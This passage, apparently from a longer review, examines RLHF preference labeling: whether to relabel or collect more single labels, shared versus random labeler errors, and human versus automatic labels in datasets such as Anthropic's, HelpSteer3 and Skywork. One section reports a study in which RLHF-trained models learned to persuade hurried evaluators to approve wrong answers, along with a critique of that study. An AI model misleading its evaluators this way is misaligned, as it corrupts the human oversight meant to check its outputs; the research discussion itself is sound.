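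Other studies are more favorable to relabeling. *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018) describes a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which noisy labels caused accuracy to level off no matter how many more examples the researchers labeled, but relabeling the same examples improved it. In *ActiveLab* (2023), a system that could either relabel an example or label a new one did at least as well as one that only labeled new examples, and its advantage grew as the labels became noisier. But that experiment had a pool of only 1,500 unlabeled examples. In 2020, OpenAI had better labelers than the ones these studies were designed for, an almost endless supply of comparisons, and a reward model that was still improving at 64,000 comparisons.

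But the theory behind single labels doesn't cover shortcuts. Khetan and colleagues assume that a worker's chance of error depends on the correct answer but not on the particular example. A labeler who goes wrong only when one summary is copied breaks that assumption. The paper's method finds bad workers by comparing each worker's labels with the trained model's predictions. If most labelers reward copying, the model will too, and the labelers who don't could look unreliable.

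Some results suggest that pooling also strengthened a shared preference for longer summaries in 2020. On the smaller supervised model's summaries, individual labelers chose the longer one 54 ± 1% of the time, and pooled labelers 61 ± 4%. On the larger feedback-trained model's summaries, the figures were 56 ± 2% and 80 ± 9%. The margin on the last figure suggests it rests on only about 20 comparisons, and the larger supervised model's summaries show no such increase. Still, pooling should strengthen a mild shared preference for length, because it cancels out the labelers' other differences but not the preference they share.

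### Why dropping weaker labels didn't help

Stiennon and colleagues tried several ways of removing the worst labels from the dataset and found that this generally made the reward model less accurate. Keeping the labels that labelers had marked as less confident worked better than dropping them, and leaving out labels from workers with lower agreement rates didn't help either.

Random error can explain this too. Suppose a dataset has $n_1$ labels of quality $s_1$ and $n_2$ of a lower quality $s_2$. Their combined signal grows with $n_1 s_1 + n_2 s_2$ and their noise with $\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}$. Adding a few of the weaker labels improves the ratio of signal to noise whenever

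$$s_2 > \frac{s_1}{2}$$

so a label is worth keeping if it is more than half as good as the rest. The average labeler in 2020 agreed with researchers 73% of the time, or 0.46 after correcting for chance. Half of that is 0.23, which corresponds to an agreement rate of about 62%. Even the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. OpenAI had already turned away recruits who failed its test and dismissed the worst performers, so few of the remaining labels were bad enough to be worth removing.

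This calculation supports both of OpenAI's choices in 2020. The team paid for careful training and monitoring, which can correct errors that labelers share. It then bought as many single labels as it could and kept nearly all of them, because the remaining errors seem to have been mostly random and a larger dataset averages those out.

The filtering results apply only to labelers like these, because the tests again measured how accurately the reward model predicted labelers' choices. If most labelers had rewarded copying, removing the labels that rewarded it would have been an improvement, but it would have lowered the model's accuracy in predicting the rest.

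## Later preference datasets that chose care or volume

In 2022, soon after OpenAI described its screening of labelers for InstructGPT, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the rival company Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic gave its labelers very little guidance. It used about 162,000 comparisons, two and a half times as many as OpenAI had collected in 2020, to train models to be helpful in conversation and avoid causing harm.

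### Anthropic's light instructions

Labelers talked to a model about any task it could do in text. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told labelers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and labelers often preferred responses with broken web links.

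About 80% of Anthropic's data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations of the roughly 20 workers who had done the most work and kept those who wrote in a varied and sophisticated way. They guessed that good writers would be good judges, and they found writing easier to check than labels. They didn't require labelers to match their own choices, as OpenAI's researchers did with candidates for InstructGPT.

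The researchers later checked their own choices against the labelers' on about 320 comparisons and agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.26, compared with 0.46 for OpenAI's training comparisons in 2020.

Agreement with researchers may be the wrong test for Anthropic's project, though. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labelers who extend the designers' own judgment, as InstructGPT's did, from labelers who provide evidence on a question the designers leave open, as Anthropic's did. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, but they had no such dataset to compare with theirs.

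Anthropic's reward model still performed well, picking the right answer on 86% of an earlier set of Anthropic's test comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People in another group's study averaged 75%. The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did. Random error in the labels would produce this pattern.

But on three of the test comparisons, the reward model was confidently wrong. In each, the assistant admits ignorance in one response and gives a thorough-sounding but misleading answer in the other. In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant apologizes and suggests Google, while the worse one says there are 270 electors in total, when there are 538. Anthropic's researchers wrote the bad response, so the reward model may have misjudged it simply because it was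 unlike the training data. Labelers who rarely check facts would also tend to share the error of rewarding answers like this one.

In another test, the researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, trained a policy against one, and scored its responses with both. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Like the InstructGPT test with held-out groups of labelers, this test couldn't reveal a preference that all the labelers shared.

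### Three minutes for a long passage

Several later experiments studied people judging under time pressure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave 35 people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right, after reading a model's answer and its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. Correct judgments earned more money.

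Each group judged outputs for 250 questions. The outputs came from a model before and after it was trained on human feedback or a substitute for it, and the judges did not know which version had produced each one.

| Task and source of the reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
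| Passages, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, and the evaluators did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

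Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so a rate of 58.5% means that the model's arguments led many evaluators to make the same error. But the time limit was the same before and after training, so the experiment measures the effect of the training, not of the time limit.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the model received only the beginning of each passage during training, which left out the information it needed in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage. Neither could learn which answer was right, so training could reward little except sounding convincing. When they supplied the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They tested only the setup with general chat preferences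 and didn't repeat the human study.

The original finding that hurried people approved more wrong answers is therefore still valid as a measurement, but it is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary training. The flaw in the setup resembles the problem in OpenAI's book project, where labelers judged summaries without the text they needed.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) did vary the time participants had, but for a critical-thinking task rather than preference labeling. Participants with enough time were better at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance. Among them, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those without one. The experiment measured individual performance, so it doesn't separate random errors from errors that participants shared.

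### Qualified labelers or automatic labels

Current practice varies widely, as two datasets from 2025 show. For one, NVIDIA paid several qualified people to judge each comparison. For the other, Skywork AI used a small amount of human checking to guide millions of automatic labels.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. Three to five people judged each comparison and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

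More than 6,400 people took part, which works out to only 20 to 30 judgments each for the comparisons that NVIDIA kept. That is far too few for a long working relationship like the one OpenAI had with its 40 InstructGPT contractors. NVIDIA relied instead on qualifications, written guidelines and overlapping labels.

NVIDIA reported agreement of 0.89 on a chance-corrected scale that penalizes large disagreements most. But it calculated this figure after keeping only the three most similar judgments of each comparison and dropping comparisons on which even those three differed widely. If five people each chose between two responses by flipping a coin, at least three would choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar judgments would give perfect agreement. The effect was weaker for NVIDIA because its labelers used a six-point scale and some comparisons had only three labelers, but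 the 0.89 still doesn't measure how often two labelers agreed before this filtering.

Labelers from one of NVIDIA's two suppliers also expressed stronger preferences than labelers from the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that the suppliers trained their labelers differently or that one group had easier requests. If training caused the difference, the labelers in each group had learned a shared habit.

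*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. A small set was checked closely by labelers, who could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labeled similar comparisons, using the human-checked ones as examples. Over eight rounds, the team focused on the kinds of comparisons that its current reward model got wrong, and accumulated about a million comparisons. Models filtered the rest without human help.

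| | HelpSteer3-Preference | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 40,476 | 26 million after filtering |
| Who chose the better response | Three to five qualified people | Mostly language models and reward models |
| Size of the reward model | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion |
| Score on RM-Bench | 82.4% | 92.8% |
| Score on JudgeBench | 73.7% | 80.0% |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench are standard tests of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The project that chose volume scored higher, but the two projects also differed in almost every other way, including their starting models and texts.

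In Skywork's experiments with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons didn't improve on the team's starting model. Training on a filtered set of about 290,000 was enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Twelve million extra labels should have averaged out much of the random error. That they didn't help suggests that the labels had mistakes in common or that the texts contained nothing new for the model to learn, but the experiment doesn't show which.

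RM-Bench also tests directly for one shared error, a preference for polished style. In its hardest setting, where style favors the worse response, the earlier 70-billion-parameter model was right 54% of the time and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model was right 86.5% of the time. Both models came from the Llama 3.1 family. A large automatic dataset evidently doesn't have to inherit the usual biases. But the filtering keeps labels that fit what the models learned from the human-checked set, so a mistake shared by the people who checked that set could spread to millions of comparisons.

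### What a fixed budget buys

The most direct test of human against automatic labels at equal cost strongly favors automatic ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on datasets of equal cost. They assumed $1.30 for a human comparison. An automatic one cost about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, including text generation. For helpfulness, $1,000 would buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 automatic ones.

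The researchers used the same base models, training method and budget for human and automatic data, and measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's output to a reference response. A few hundred dollars of automatic data brought models close to their best results, while the same amount spent on human data barely improved most of them. On helpfulness, two of the three models did better with $13,000 of human data from HelpSteer3 than they did at their best with automatic data.

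On summaries, human data never caught up with automatic data. The human comparisons came from OpenAI's 2020 project, whose labelers had learned to agree closely with the researchers. With $13,000 worth of these comparisons, the Llama model won 59% of the time, compared with 72% for the best automatic dataset. The Qwen model's win rate started at 41%, fell to 20% with 230 human comparisons, and reached only 53% with 12,000.

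This doesn't show that careful judgments are less useful than automatic ones, because training began by imitating the preferred response in each pair, so the quality of the texts mattered as well as the choices between them. The summaries in OpenAI's dataset came largely from its 2020 models and Reddit users, while a newer language model wrote the automatically generated ones. To compare the judgments fairly, people and language models would need to label the same pairs.

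Another weakness is that a language model scored the results, and it may favor the same kinds of output as the language model that labeled the automatic data. Two of the researchers checked 50 summary comparisons each. The scoring model agreed with one 78% of the time and with the other 66%, and the two researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time. The scoring model is therefore unlikely to be a very poor judge, but with 50 comparisons the standard error is 6 or 7 percentage points.

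The price is uncertain too. Banerjee and colleagues took the $1.30 figure from an earlier Anthropic project and applied it to every human dataset. Their conclusions held for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but HelpSteer3 used three to five specialists per comparison, which would probably cost more than $1.60 and make the dataset look worse at equal cost.

At equal numbers of comparisons, training on HelpSteer3 gave better results than training on Anthropic's lightly supervised data, even though the test questions came from Anthropic's dataset. Training on a third dataset, which inferred preferences from Reddit votes, made models worse. These results match how carefully each dataset was made, but other differences may also have contributed, since HelpSteer3 contains responses from newer models and Reddit comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

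Collecting more automatic labels also had limits. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000. The labeling model had voted 32 times on every pair, and about 90% of the votes matched the majority, so little random error remained. The researchers suspect that data from one text generator and one judge soon stopped providing new information. Splitting $13,000 between human and automatic data didn't help either. Skywork got more from its human labels by using them to guide the automatic labeling.

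*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three existing datasets to simulate ways of dividing fixed labeling budgets among items. Spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them in all 15 settings, significantly so in 14. A second label on the same item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. This supports OpenAI's decision to collect single labels. But the study measured how well a few labels predicted those of the other labelers, so it tests random error and can't detect errors that labelers share.

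*Minority Reports* (2025) has the same limit. It describes a method that cut image-labeling costs by 35% by stopping the collection of repeated labels early, while keeping more than 99.9% of the majority labels. This measure would count keeping a majority label as a success even if most workers had made the same mistake.

A theoretical paper, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), recommends more effort per comparison when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons when labels are cheap. The extra effort goes into finding the best of several outputs before comparing it with another. The paper says this takes at most $\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ judgments for $N$ outputs, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes $N-1$ judgments, or seven for eight outputs. The extra care therefore takes more work than the paper suggests. The paper analyzes what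 can be learned from a comparison and does not test either kind of error.

### Better tools and clearer questions

None of these budget studies varied how carefully the same people worked. Liu and colleagues at Skywork came closer. They gave the same labelers three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help, then measured the average score of the resulting reward models on standard tests:

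| What labelers had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also the full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The three sets had produced models within 0.6 points of each other before the labelers did any work, so the first gain could be noise, but the last gain is clearly larger. The standard tests had their own answers, so labelers couldn't raise the score just by agreeing with each other. The tools may have helped by preventing careless slips or by exposing false claims that most people would believe, and the scores don't show which. The experiment also didn't hold the budget constant. The full procedure probably took longer, and the same money might have bought many more of the simpler labels.

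Asking labelers clearer questions may be an easier way to improve agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking crowdworkers for one overall preference with asking about helpfulness and safety separately, on responses from the same round of the project. Workers agreed with each other 62% of the time on the overall question, 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33, respectively. Agreement with the researchers also rose, so the workers hadn't simply settled on a rule of their own. This comparison is a small test of OpenAI's 2019 suggestion to ask labelers clearer questions, though answering two questions takes more work than answering one.

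Researchers can also use training to create a shared preference deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people to judge by a rule that suited the learning algorithm, and their choices then fitted the rule better. Rewording the question improved the fit less consistently. The experiments measured how well people followed the rule, so following a bad rule would have scored just as well.

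### Crowds that lean one way

Recent datasets differ in how far labelers share their mistakes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers labeled TikTok material for hate speech. They agreed only moderately with each other (0.43 to 0.49 after correction for chance). An expert who hadn't seen their labels then judged 120 items and agreed with the majority on 88% of them (0.73 after the same kind of correction). Some of that difference is expected, because majorities usually do better than individuals. But if most of the labelers had misunderstood hate speech in the same way, the expert would have disagreed with the majority much more often.

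*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives less reassuring evidence about pooling workers' ratings. It had 468 online workers assess 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five workers per response. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' average score more closely than a typical worker agreed with the average of the others. When the model and the workers differed, the researchers tended to side with the model, and they suggested that the workers lacked knowledge of the subject or didn't spend enough time. This favors automatic labels, although it rests on the researchers' impression from reading cases.

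In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found clearer signs of shared error in two preference datasets. Labelers who answered inconsistently also leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. However, removing a few labelers can reverse a close vote, and the new verdict isn't necessarily better.
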